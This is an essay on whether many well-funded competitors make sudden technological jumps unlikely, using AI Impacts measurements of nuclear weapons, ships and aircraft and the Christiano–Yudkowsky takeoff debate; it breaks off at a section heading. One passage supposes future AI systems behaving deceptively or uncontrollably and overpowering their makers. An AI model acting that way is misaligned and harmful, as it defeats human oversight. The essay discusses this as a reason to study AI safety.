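# Do few competitors and concentrated investment predict sudden jumps in technology?

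## What the argument claims

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over whether it will improve in steps that others can follow or in a sudden leap. One argument for steps is based on competition. When many well-funded rivals have worked on something for years, they have already made the easy improvements, and the rest come a little at a time. An enormous improvement may come all at once if few people have tried to improve something before. Many rich companies are competing to build better AI, so by this argument a sudden leap is unlikely.

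Supporters of this argument most need to explain the atomic bomb. In 1940, the strongest explosives had less than double the power of TNT per kilogram, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). Five years later, the atomic bomb had 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, a more than two-thousandfold improvement in one step. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the bomb, worked in secret and had few rivals, none of them close to success. By contrast, several American and Chinese AI companies, with billions of dollars behind them, release competing models within months of one another, and anyone can pay to try them. If secrecy and weak competition explain why the bomb came so abruptly, then the bomb is a poor guide to AI.

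### Jumps, slopes and leads

The argument concerns only one kind of sudden progress, the jump, which is an advance far above what the past trend predicted. Much of the literature calls this a discontinuity. The research group AI Impacts, which published Grace's article, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where the rating of the best programs rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress at once. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do.) Its *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the same measure and puts the nuclear bomb at about seven thousand years. Jumps of more than a century are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous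 progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that clearly brought that much progress at once on some interesting measure.

A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen with or without a jump. If chess programs had gained 50 rating points a year until 2007 and 100 points a year from then on, the slope would have changed without a jump. The argument from competition is compatible with such changes. Heavy investment by rivals may well speed up a field, and progress can be very fast but still smooth.

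A lead is the gap between the best actor and the second best at one moment. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, from its first test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949. Leads and jumps are easy to confuse because the bomb involved both, but a lead can exist where the trend shows no jump. According to the figures in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a ton of explosive power cost about the same from nuclear weapons as from conventional ones during the war, so there was no dramatic change in cost. A four-year lead in the weapons would still have been a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose one's will on everyone else.

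A field is contested when several independent actors spend heavily on improving the same measure. For example, TSMC, Samsung and Intel all spend billions of dollars a year on packing more transistors into the same area of an advanced computer chip. A field is neglected when few people work on it or they have little money, as with nuclear fission explosives before 1939.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to an overwhelming one. People dispute how long it will last and how smooth it will be. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest economic change in modern history. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy has lately grown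 3 or 4 percent a year and takes about two decades to double.

### The argument in steps

Supporters have stated the argument in several forms, mostly in blog posts and online debates. Set out in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Where people have spent little effort on improving something, large and easy gains may remain.
2. Large rewards attract many investors.
3. Many investors take the easy gains early, so later progress comes in small steps.
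4. General AI capability offers very large rewards, and many well-funded developers already compete to improve it.
5. Therefore a jump in general AI capability is unlikely.

The claim that easy gains remain where little effort has gone is about technology, specifically what there is to discover and the order in which people tend to discover it. Researchers usually try the easy and obvious improvements first, so a field they have already worked on heavily should have fewer easy, unexpected gains left than one they have barely touched.

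The claim that rewards attract investors is about society, and it holds only if somebody knows that the reward exists. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use, so no government had considered the investment and rejected it. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national income. The bomb therefore shows that a reward can stay unknown until shortly before somebody obtains it, not that investors ignore rewards they know about. This is a different weakness in the argument, and perhaps a more serious one for AI.

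The argument that many investors lead to small steps combines a claim about behavior, that people search hard for improvements, with a claim about nature, that there are many small improvements to find. AI Impacts gives an early version of it in the same article, suggesting that progress may be smooth on the measures people care about most for these two reasons. Competition cannot create small improvements where none exist. If there had been only one way to make a better explosive, with nothing between TNT and fission, a hundred rival laboratories would have found fission sooner than one laboratory, but the jump in explosive power would have been the same size.

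Christiano fills this gap by arguing that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will normally build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an enormously powerful AI would itself transform the world. If both claims hold, the weaker AI would be very valuable, competitors would have every reason to build it as soon as they could, and the stronger AI would arrive as the next step in a series. If the weaker version were nearly useless, nobody would profit by building it, and competition would do little to make progress gradual.

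The premise about AI describes present conditions, most of them social. A government could change them by merging the leading developers into one project. The premise also makes the technical assumption that developers are competing on the measure that will turn out to matter. A hundred firms trying to build better chatbots would give little protection against a jump if the decisive advance came from a different kind of system that only one of them had thought to try.

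Christiano makes much the same distinction between technology and society. Christiano thinks there is a strong regularity in technology that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and a somewhat weaker one in how societies behave, that larger returns usually attract more people. Either regularity alone would make it rare for a small group with a small idea to change the world suddenly.

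None of these premises is a law, so the conclusion can only be a probability. Christiano believes the argument but has still put the chance of a takeoff too abrupt to pass the four-year test at around 30 percent, so "unlikely" in this debate does not mean negligible.

To bear on AI, the evidence also has to compare how often contested fields jump with how often neglected ones do. The fact that most past jumps came in neglected fields proves little by itself, because most fields may be neglected. Suppose that 90 fields out of 100 are neglected and 10 are contested, and that one field in ten jumps in each group over some period. Nine of the ten jumps then happen in neglected fields, even though a neglected field is no more likely to jump than a contested one.

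### Few competitors, little past effort, a surge of money

Accounts of the Manhattan Project tend to combine three separate conditions: only a handful of people were working on the problem, nobody had tried it before, and they suddenly received enormous sums. Each condition can occur without the others, and each would cause a jump in a different way, if it causes one at all.

Competition depends on how many independent groups are working on a technology and how spending is divided among them. Investment is concentrated when one or a few groups control most of the spending, whatever the total. A group without close rivals can skip the intermediate versions of its product, or build them and keep them hidden, because nobody will beat it to the market. A technology with concentrated investment can still receive a lot of money and work. For example, the Dutch company ASML became the only maker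 of the machines that print the most advanced chips after decades of work and many billions of dollars.

Low past effort in a field matters because it leaves easy gains for whoever works on it next. However, the amount of past effort depends on how broadly the field is defined. For example, armies had paid for better explosives for centuries before anyone paid to develop fission explosives.

A surge of money speeds up progress, even without any unusual discovery. Suppose that every $100 million of research buys the same amount of improvement, and that annual spending, after years at $100 million, rises to $1 billion. Ten years of progress at the old rate now take one year. Each dollar still buys the same improvement, but a graph of progress over time turns sharply upward, and if the researchers reveal only the finished product, outsiders see a jump. This can happen even when many projects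 compete. In 2020, governments and companies poured money into Covid-19 vaccines, and dozens of developers competed for it.

The atomic bomb met all three conditions. Its builders had few serious rivals, and they had almost no earlier work to build on because physicists mostly came to think a bomb feasible only from about 1939. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* recounts that within a few years the United States went from spending next to nothing to running a program that cost roughly 1 percent of its 1943 national income, spread over several years. Because the three conditions occurred together, the bomb alone cannot show which of them mattered. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that the causation runs the other way, and that the money came because physicists already foresaw a huge gain and knew that small yearly sums would never achieve it.

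AI differs from the bomb in having many competitors and a large stock of past work. But spending on AI, like spending on the bomb, has risen very fast. Anyone who sets the bomb aside because "the conditions were different" can therefore cite at most two of the three differences. Christiano concedes the point about money for extreme cases, and would move toward the opposing view if investment rose from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year.

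### Who disputes it, and what depends on the answer

Christiano, who researches how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, is the best-known advocate of the argument, though the expectation of gradual progress is older. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander traces the disagreement to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next. Yudkowsky, who has since debated Christiano too, expects AI to cross a threshold and doubts that many investors will have backed the right approach beforehand.

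Grace explains that Yudkowsky's favorite nuclear comparison is to a nuclear pile, not to nuclear explosives. A pile is a stack of fissile material that goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as its builders add more. The threshold at which this happens depends on physics, not on the number of builders. An argument about competition can therefore answer the comparison only indirectly, by giving reasons to think that AI has no such threshold, or that rival developers will have built many useful things close to it.

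The practical question is whether people will have weaker systems to learn from before powerful ones arrive. *MIRI Conversations: Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, which describes a 2021 exchange between the two men, contrasts a world in which AI has already had a major impact before AGI with one in which AGI arrives as a phase change. In the gradual world, developers would first meet deceptive or uncontrollable behavior in systems too weak to do irreparable damage. They could test remedies, and governments could legislate in response to real accidents. After a jump, the first system able to overpower its makers might also be the first in which anyone could study the problem.

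AI Impacts adds that planning for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or for a single momentous release of an AI system, makes most sense if a large jump is likely, since both arguably require one. The nuclear case gives some reason to doubt that a decisive advantage requires a large jump, because a lead of a few years might have been enough. Smooth progress may also leave too little time to respond. If capabilities double every few months, a dangerous system may follow the one that could have served as a warning before anyone can finish investigating an accident, let alone pass a law.

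## How to measure whether a technology jumped

Almost every famous invention looks sudden in hindsight, so testing the argument from competition requires a rule for deciding which ones were sudden. AI Impacts developed such a rule between 2015 and 2019 and applied it to nearly forty records of technological progress, including building heights, bridge spans and the speed of Atlantic crossings.

### Years of progress at once

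AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure, which comes down to four steps.

1. Choose a measure of progress. For cotton gins, the machines that take the seeds out of cotton, it could be the pounds of cotton that one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a pound, or even the number of injuries.
2. Collect the best value known at each date.
3. For each new record, decide what the trend had been until then. A linear trend adds the same amount every year and an exponential trend adds the same percentage. The researchers choose by eye, lean toward exponential in doubtful cases, and take the average rate between the first and last points of the trend.
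4. Calculate how many years the old trend would have needed to reach the new record, and subtract the years that actually passed since the previous one.

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and somebody now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in one day has a jump of zero, since it has only caught up with its trend.

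AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. Counting in years lets us compare ships with explosives, but it makes large jumps much easier to find in slow fields than in fast ones. If a record grows by 0.1 percent a year, an improvement of about 10 percent equals a century of progress. A century of progress is an improvement of about a quadrillion times if the record doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip did for decades. The Washington Monument was only 6 percent taller than the tallest structure before it, but it counts as a jump of 106 years because the height record had risen so slowly for thousands of years. Fields with many well-funded rivals tend to move fast, and neglected ones tend to move slowly. Some of the apparent link between neglect and large jumps could therefore come from the unit of measurement, so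 it helps to compare the sizes of the improvements too.

Finally, a researcher judges whether each jump clearly breaks with an established trend. AI Impacts calls a jump robust if it does. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counts 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. Only 15 of these were robust, and ten of those were large. Grace expects that closer checking would change many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten large, robust jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

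The researchers also searched for jumps, starting from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Their collection therefore cannot show how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

### The atomic bomb by weight

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale. The plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500.

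If the old trend was exponential, its yearly growth rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of the total improvement, divided by the number of years:

ln(2 / 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.00139, or about 0.14 percent a year.

At that rate, the improvement from 2 to 4,500 would have taken

ln(4,500 / 2) / 0.00139 = about 5,600 years.

AI Impacts used less rounded figures, 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 and 1.85 for the best explosive of 1942. These make the old trend a little slower and the jump about 6,800 years, hence the figure of seven thousand. Without the early gunpowder figure, the jump is still more than three thousand years. The estimate also slightly understates the jump, because AI Impacts divided the bomb's power by the weight of the whole device but counted only the explosive material in conventional weapons. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) makes the same comparison in doublings.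 Relative effectiveness doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years and then more than eleven times in one step.

A linear trend gives an unrealistic answer because it treats every unit of improvement as equally hard. The old explosives gained 1.5 units in 1,000 years, or 0.0015 a year, and at that pace the remaining 4,498 units would have taken about three million years. Going from 0.5 to 2 made explosives four times as powerful, while going from 2 to 3.5 would have less than doubled their power, yet on a linear trend both take a thousand years. The bomb is a large jump on either trend, but in less extreme cases the choice of trend can determine whether a change counts as a jump at all.

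### The atomic bomb by cost

Weight matters to an air force that has to carry the bomb, but a government that wants as much explosive power as possible for its money would look at cost. Measured by cost, the atomic bomb was not a jump. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Making an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the summer of 1946.

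These numbers are rough. The cost of making a bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, what the bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The TNT price covers only the raw explosive, not the casing or fuse. There are too few older prices to establish a trend, so nobody can say how many years of progress at the earlier rate the change represents. The first atomic bombs may have been more expensive than conventional explosives.

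*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death of atomic bombing and firebombing. It estimates that the two were about equal during World War II, but that atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper by 1950. If that is right, the trend in cost per death became much steeper after 1945, but there was no jump when atomic bombs were first used.

A commenter on the same article doubts that cost per ton of TNT is the right measure, since a long bombing campaign and a single mission are not interchangeable even if they release the same energy. The commenter would instead measure the time needed to destroy a target. That measure is also debatable, because nearly three hundred American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945. The atomic bomb greatly reduced the number of aircraft needed to destroy a city without greatly shortening the time.

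Cost-effectiveness is an especially relevant measure for testing the argument from competition. AI Impacts notes that some theories of gradual progress predict smooth improvement in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in explosive power per kilogram. Buyers compare what they get for their money, so rivals have most reason to seek every small improvement in cost-effectiveness. The atomic bomb is therefore weaker evidence against the argument than its jump of seven thousand years' progress in explosive power per kilogram suggests. But a smooth cost curve would do little to reassure a government that wants to know whether a new weapon will overturn the balance of power, because with the bomb one aircraft could destroy a city.

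The same invention can be a jump for one use and no progress for another. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took more than a week. According to Grace, this was a large jump for short messages, but ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and launched in 1858, was about six times as large as any earlier ship. The size of the jump depends greatly on which curve one draws through the earlier ships, though the ship's own size depends little on which measure one picks.

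AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) has no long record for civilian ships and uses the largest ships of the Royal Navy instead. This seems reasonable, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only slightly bigger than the biggest warships. In tonnage, an old British measure of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width, the naval record rose from 1,522 in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. On an exponential trend, that is growth of 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, so

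ln(22,990 / 3,853) / 0.00426 = about 419 years,

and subtracting the three years since 1855 leaves a jump of 416 years.

However, the percentage growth of naval ships kept rising, so a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date, fits them better than steady percentage growth. One divided by the cube of the tonnage fell by about the same amount each year and was on course to reach zero around 1869, when the curve implies infinitely large ships. In 1855, then, no possible ship could be more than 14 years ahead of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was nearly 14 years ahead, and subtracting the three years that had passed leaves a jump of 11. A ship a hundred times larger would also have scored 11. If one measures ships by weight instead of tonnage, the jump is 407 years under steady percentage growth and about 13 under the hyperbola.

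The rest of the world caught up in 1901, after 43 years, with a liner of greater gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Neither curve predicted this. The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in 1869, while the other curve implied that catching up would take four centuries. The hyperbola described the past better but was still a bad forecast, and a forecaster in 1857 could not have known when it would fail. The same problem arises with any trend that has been accelerating. Almost nothing counts as a jump if one assumes that the acceleration will continue, but many ordinary records do if one assumes that it will stop.

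### Gaps in the record

Too little data can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, as when historians know of only one ship from 1700 and one from 1800. Columbus's second voyage was faster than his first and comes out 1,465 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts suggests it was faster because crossing times vary by chance, the crew had gained experience, and this time they were trying to reach the Americas. With a longer history of crossings, the first voyage would probably not have been a record.

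The printing press shows the same problem. The figures for book production are about a century apart and the trend is noisy, so it is not remarkable for production to be a hundred years ahead of the trend. Grace found that the jump after the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. Printing more clearly changed the slope of the trend.

Researchers can sometimes limit the uncertainty caused by missing records. In one case, they found no records for Atlantic passenger speed in the fifteen years before the supersonic airliner Concorde set one, so they could not rule out that a faster aircraft had come in between. But the fastest subsonic crossing, in 1979, used an aircraft from 1965. Even if such an aircraft had made the same crossing in 1965 and nobody had recorded it, Concorde would still have been about twenty years ahead.

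Gaps in the records also complicate comparisons between contested and neglected fields. People keep good records of things they compete over. For example, shipping companies competed from 1841 to 1909 for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner across the Atlantic, and the records for those years are dense and probably reliable. Neglected fields are more likely to have gaps, which produce false jumps. Restricting the comparison to robust jumps helps, but it may also remove real jumps in fields where nobody was keeping records.

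### Thresholds

Some jumps are real but come from steady progress that the measure did not capture until the technology crossed a threshold. In 1919, the British aviators John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at an average of 106 knots, when the fastest liners travelled at about 26. AI Impacts calculated that the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

Aircraft had gained speed gradually before they first crossed the Atlantic in 1919. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 could already reach about 26 knots, roughly the record for a liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early airplanes flew a few hundred feet, and the crossing required some 1,600 miles. For sixteen years, aircraft gained speed and range together without affecting the record for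 Atlantic crossings. Once they could fly far enough, all the speed they had gained showed up in that record at once. The airspeed record shows no jump at that time.

Long-range missiles had to produce an even sharper break. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. To cross the Atlantic it needs to reach about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. The first working intercontinental missile, in 1957, therefore had to be many times faster than the old record. Grace notes that someone who tracked rocket speeds as well as aircraft speeds could have predicted this.

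Competition does not prevent jumps of this kind. Several crews were competing for the same newspaper prize when Alcock and Brown took off. A threshold turns gradual improvement on one measure into a jump on another, no matter how many people are making the improvements. But competition may produce a visible record of the gradual improvement, which would give some warning to an observer who watches the right measures.

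### Choosing the measure afterward

With so many measures and curves available, a critic can reasonably suspect that people choose the ones that suit them. A commenter made this charge against *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an article by AI Impacts researcher Rick Korzekwa. The commenter argued that people who wanted to explain away the nuclear jump searched through measures until they found one, explosive power per dollar, on which the bomb looked ordinary. In the commenter's view, the important fact was that nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives, which nobody could have learned by extrapolating from the history of TNT. The commenter objected that the theory of gradual progress "explains everything and therefore nothing" if people may pick any measure and any period, because they will always find some smooth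 curve.

Korzekwa replied that the article does not claim a law. In Korzekwa's view, most new technologies are nearly useless at first, and nuclear weapons were an exception that should count as evidence and make people more worried about AGI. This answers the charge that Korzekwa was explaining the bomb away, but it does not settle how to choose a measure fairly. That choice matters a great deal. In Grace's count, which includes jumps that were not robust, product features such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7.

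Someone looking for a jump can nearly always find a measure that shows one, which is why AI Impacts excludes measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Supporters of the argument from competition may also be tempted to choose measures that suit their view. They expect smooth progress on the measures people care about most, but if they identify those measures by where progress was smooth, no evidence could count against them. They have to choose the measure before looking at the record, based on what buyers were paying for or what rivals were trying to improve.

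## How to measure how contested a field was

To test whether competition prevents jumps, a researcher also has to measure both how many rivals a field had and how much they spent in total, because a field can have many rivals with little money or a single rival with a lot.

### What to count

Five quantities matter.

- **The number of independent actors.** Two laboratories with the same owner count as one, because the owner can close either of them or keep both sets of results secret. Actors who failed also count. If historians remember only the winners, every field will look emptier than it was.
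- **Total spending**, both in a typical year and added up over earlier years. The accumulated sum is a rough guide to how many easy improvements people have already found.
- **Growth in spending**, since a surge can make progress look abrupt.
- **Concentration**, meaning how unevenly the actors divide the spending.
- **Directness**, meaning how much of the spending aims at the measure in question.

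Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. One squares each actor's share of the total and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

If five rivals have 20 percent each, the index is 5 × 0.20² = 0.20. If one has 80 percent and the other four have 5 percent each, it is 0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. A field with a single actor scores 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal rivals that would produce the same score, which is 5 in the first example and about 1.5 in the second. Counting the actors would give five in both.

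The index does not change if everybody spends ten times as much, so it cannot replace a measure of total spending. It also does not measure how many ideas each actor tries. The Manhattan Project developed several methods of enriching uranium at once, while rival companies sometimes all copy the same design.

Shares of spending can also be a poor predictor of who is about to succeed. In the years before 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, received about $70,000 to build an airplane, most of it from the US War Department. His airplane crashed into the Potomac River nine days before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew theirs, which had cost them less than $1,000. If we count only these two projects, Langley had nearly all the money, and the Herfindahl index is about 0.97.

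Directness is the hardest of the five to measure. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano argues that heavy investment in better software gives no reason to expect slow progress at the board game Go, because very few people had invested in better Go programs and a serious effort could achieve a lot. Suppose that two car companies each spend $5 billion a year on research, but only $100 million of the total goes to making batteries lighter, and one company spends $90 million of that. The index is 0.50 for car research and 0.82 for lighter batteries. However, spending with another purpose may still help. The Wrights benefited from what car makers had learned about gasoline engines, although no car maker was trying to fly.

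### Three invented fields

These quantities can rank the same fields in different orders, as three invented cases show.

| Field | Actors | Spending this year | Spending over the previous 20 years | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many poor rivals | 50 | $1 million | $20 million | 0.02 |
| Two rich rivals | 2 | $10 billion | $200 billion | 0.50 |
| One rich actor after years of neglect | 11 | $2 billion | $20 million | almost 1 |

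The fifty poor rivals are equal in size, and so are the two rich ones. In the neglected field, ten small laboratories shared $1 million a year for two decades before a government started a $2 billion program.

The field with fifty poor rivals is the most contested when measured by the number of actors or the Herfindahl index, but those rivals have probably found only the cheap improvements. If the next improvement needs a $100 million machine, none of them can try it, and the first group to raise the money may produce a jump.

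The argument from competition gives the strongest reason to expect smooth progress in the field with two rich rivals, even though that field has the fewest actors. The two companies have already spent $200 billion looking for improvements, and neither can safely hold back a better product for long. Another year of spending adds only 5 percent to that total.

In the neglected field, by contrast, the government spends a hundred times as much in one year as everyone combined spent in the previous twenty. The number of actors barely reflects this, because it only rises from ten to eleven. The Herfindahl index reflects the dominance of one actor but not the years of neglect. It would be just as high for a monopolist that had spent $2 billion every year for two decades and had probably used up far more of the easy gains.

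### The boundary problem

All of these quantities depend on how the field is defined. In 1903, heavier-than-air flight was a small field, with only a handful of people besides the Wrights and Langley seriously trying to build a powered airplane. Flight as a whole was busier. People had flown in balloons for 120 years, Ferdinand von Zeppelin had launched a large rigid airship in 1900, and Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize of 100,000 francs in 1901 for flying an airship around the Eiffel Tower.

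A commenter on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky used this example to argue that the theory's predictions depend on how one defines a field. If a technology jumps, a supporter of the theory can always find a narrow field around it that few people were working in. The commenter also cited startups that succeeded where large companies failed. A supporter can say that the startup was the only company working on its problem, but that doesn't explain why the field should be that problem rather than software as a whole.

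The difficulty is worse for a forecast. The commenter imagines a small group inventing an unexpected "Technology X", which suddenly produces an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Supporters could correctly say that Technology X was not crowded, even though AI was. But this would not have helped anyone predict the jump, because nobody knew beforehand that Technology X was the field to look at.

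Critics of the argument can do the reverse and define the field so broadly that every jump seems to come from a contested one. Christiano estimates that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending during the war, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of percent of munitions spending. The project was therefore a small part of a large contest if the field is munitions, but it accounted for nearly all the spending if the field is fission weapons.

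The field's boundary also affects whether there was a jump at all. The Wrights' longest flight on their first day covered 852 feet, which was a breakthrough for airplanes but far short of a distance record for powered aircraft. Santos-Dumont's airship had flown about seven miles two years earlier. Anyone who calls the field neglected because few people built airplanes should therefore measure the jump among airplanes too. Measuring it among all aircraft would mean counting the money spent on airships as well.

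### Draw the boundary around what people pay for

One reply is to define a field by the result buyers want and include every way of achieving it. Christiano would be surprised if a technology few people were working on suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money.

This works well for the airplane. Armies wanted to observe the enemy from above, and wealthy passengers wanted to travel. Airships and balloons already did both to some extent, so they belong in the field. The first airplane did neither job better, so it was not a jump in the field that buyers cared about. Its inventors' lack of competition therefore needs no special explanation.

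The same rule weakens the argument when applied to the atomic bomb. Governments at war were paying for the power to destroy targets, so the field was munitions, and several great powers were spending enormous sums on it. If the United States had accounted for 35 percent of the spending and four other powers had split the rest equally, the Herfindahl index would have been about 0.23, nearly as low as for five equal rivals. With the field defined this way, the bomb was a jump in explosive power per kilogram in a heavily contested field. Supporters of the argument can still point out that it was no jump in cost, but they cannot say that it came from a neglected field. They might reply that most munitions spending bought more shells and bombs, not research into better ones. That is a fair point about directness, provided that they apply it to every other field.

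The rule also assumes that people know what they will want, so it is easy to apply to faster ships or cheaper light but harder to apply to an invention that does something no buyer had thought of. A researcher who uses hindsight to decide what buyers wanted reintroduces the original problem.

### Expect narrow fields to be jumpier

Another commenter sees no problem for the theory. They expect narrower fields to progress more jumpily, because in a broad field the ups and downs of many small ones partly cancel out. If so, the theory should predict smoother progress when a field is defined more broadly, and it can still be tested by comparing contested and neglected fields of similar breadth.

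That seems right but incomplete, because how much a jump in one technology affects the whole field depends on how one combines the measures. Suppose a field contains 100 military technologies, of which 99 improve by 2 percent and one becomes 2,000 times as good. The ordinary average of these improvement factors is about 21. The geometric average, which is the hundredth root of their product, is about 1.10, a gain of 10 percent. The first commenter raised this difficulty about the Manhattan Project, which might be a small jump in military technology averaged over all its branches, even though its own branch had an outsized effect.

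The reply therefore rescues the theory as a claim about broad fields, but gives less reassurance about any particular technology within them.

### Look for money before the new approach wins

Christiano also replies that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field, people may ignore it until it overtakes the old approach, but in an important field they usually notice that it is improving faster and invest heavily in it well before then. Christiano gives solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. By the time the new approach becomes important, its own narrow field is contested too, so it matters less how broadly the field is defined.

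Christiano applies this to the Wrights in the conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and airplanes became more like an industry as they improved. Christiano thinks this is closely related to why so few people had worked on the first one. Yudkowsky thinks the Flyer is as good a comparison for AGI as the atomic bomb is. Christiano and colleagues describe the underlying disagreement as one between "innovation" and "industry", meaning whether AGI will resemble a single invention or the combined output of a large business.

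The later history of the airplane supports Christiano's view. More than twenty airplanes flew at an international meeting in Reims in 1909, and governments spent heavily on them during World War I. Yet the airship *Graf Zeppelin* carried passengers across the Atlantic in 1928, eleven years before airplanes began a regular passenger service on the route. An observer in the 1920s had plenty of time to see that airplanes were attracting money and improving quickly.

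The atomic bomb passes only half of this test, because heavy investment began about three years before the bomb outperformed conventional explosives, but nearly all of it went to one secret project. Early investment therefore doesn't guarantee competitors or a public record of progress. The same can happen on a smaller scale when a company works privately for years before announcing a product. Christiano accepts that outsiders may then see a jump where insiders saw steady progress, but he thinks such projects are becoming smaller relative to the whole field of AI.

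The reply is also weak where no inferior version is possible, because there may be no early product to attract rivals. This could happen if a project has a fixed cost equal to a significant share of national income and nobody can build a smaller version first. An AI system could also become dangerous before it is a good commercial product, so investors who notice a new approach when it starts to earn money may notice it too late for safety.

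### Fixing the choices in advance

Christiano used a graph of the strength of Go programs, measured in handicap stones, and Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have chosen that unit in hindsight. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional player. Nobody can have drawn a graph to explain away a result that came later, though an old graph can still mislead.

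A researcher can apply the same discipline to a whole comparison.

1. Write down what buyers or governments were paying for, using documents from before the possible jump, and include every approach to it that people were then trying. Neural networks before 2012, for example, belong with the other methods of recognizing images.
2. Choose the measure of progress and the type of trend before looking at the result.
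3. Use the same boundary to measure the jump and the competition.
4. Record all five quantities at a fixed date, perhaps five years before the possible jump, so that money attracted by an early success does not make a neglected field look contested. Then record how they changed up to the jump.
5. Include failed projects and, where records allow, secret ones.
6. Apply the same rules to fields that did not jump.
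7. Repeat the comparison with one narrower and one broader boundary. If the answer changes, report both results.

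## Why more independent effort should smooth progress, and when it would not

Even if a fair comparison found that contested fields jump less often, we would still need to explain why more effort should make progress smoother and not merely faster. In the 2021 discussion of Christiano's views, one commenter proposed a model with two parameters, how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. For a given lumpiness, the commenter expected progress to be smoother with more people, so AI would advance more smoothly in a world of a trillion people. A critic agreed that progress in such a world would be faster, but asked why it would be smoother.

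### Averaging

The usual answer is that independent ups and downs partly cancel. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a field's progress in one year is the sum of K independent discoveries, and that more effort simply means more discoveries. Their sizes have mean m and standard deviation s, which measures how widely they vary. The yearly total then averages Km and typically varies by s√K, so its relative fluctuation is

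s√K / (Km) = s / (m√K).

Quadrupling the number of discoveries halves the fluctuation. If s equals m, the fluctuation is 50 percent with four discoveries a year and 10 percent with 100.

Progress becomes smoother only relative to the trend, while the absolute fluctuation grows from 2m with four discoveries a year to 10m with 100. Suppose that one discovery in a thousand is enormous. The small field makes one every 250 years on average, and the large field makes one every ten. A discovery 40 times the average size is worth ten years of progress in the small field but less than five months in the large one, because the large field progresses much faster. Averaging therefore offers little reassurance to someone who fears a particular step in ability, however fast the field was already moving.

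The calculation also depends on the number of discoveries, not the number of owners. One laboratory that makes 100 independent discoveries a year progresses as smoothly as 25 laboratories that make four each. Averaging is therefore stronger evidence that more effort smooths progress than that more competition does. Competition matters if a single owner would have everyone pursue the same idea, or would hide the intermediate results.

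### Heavy tails

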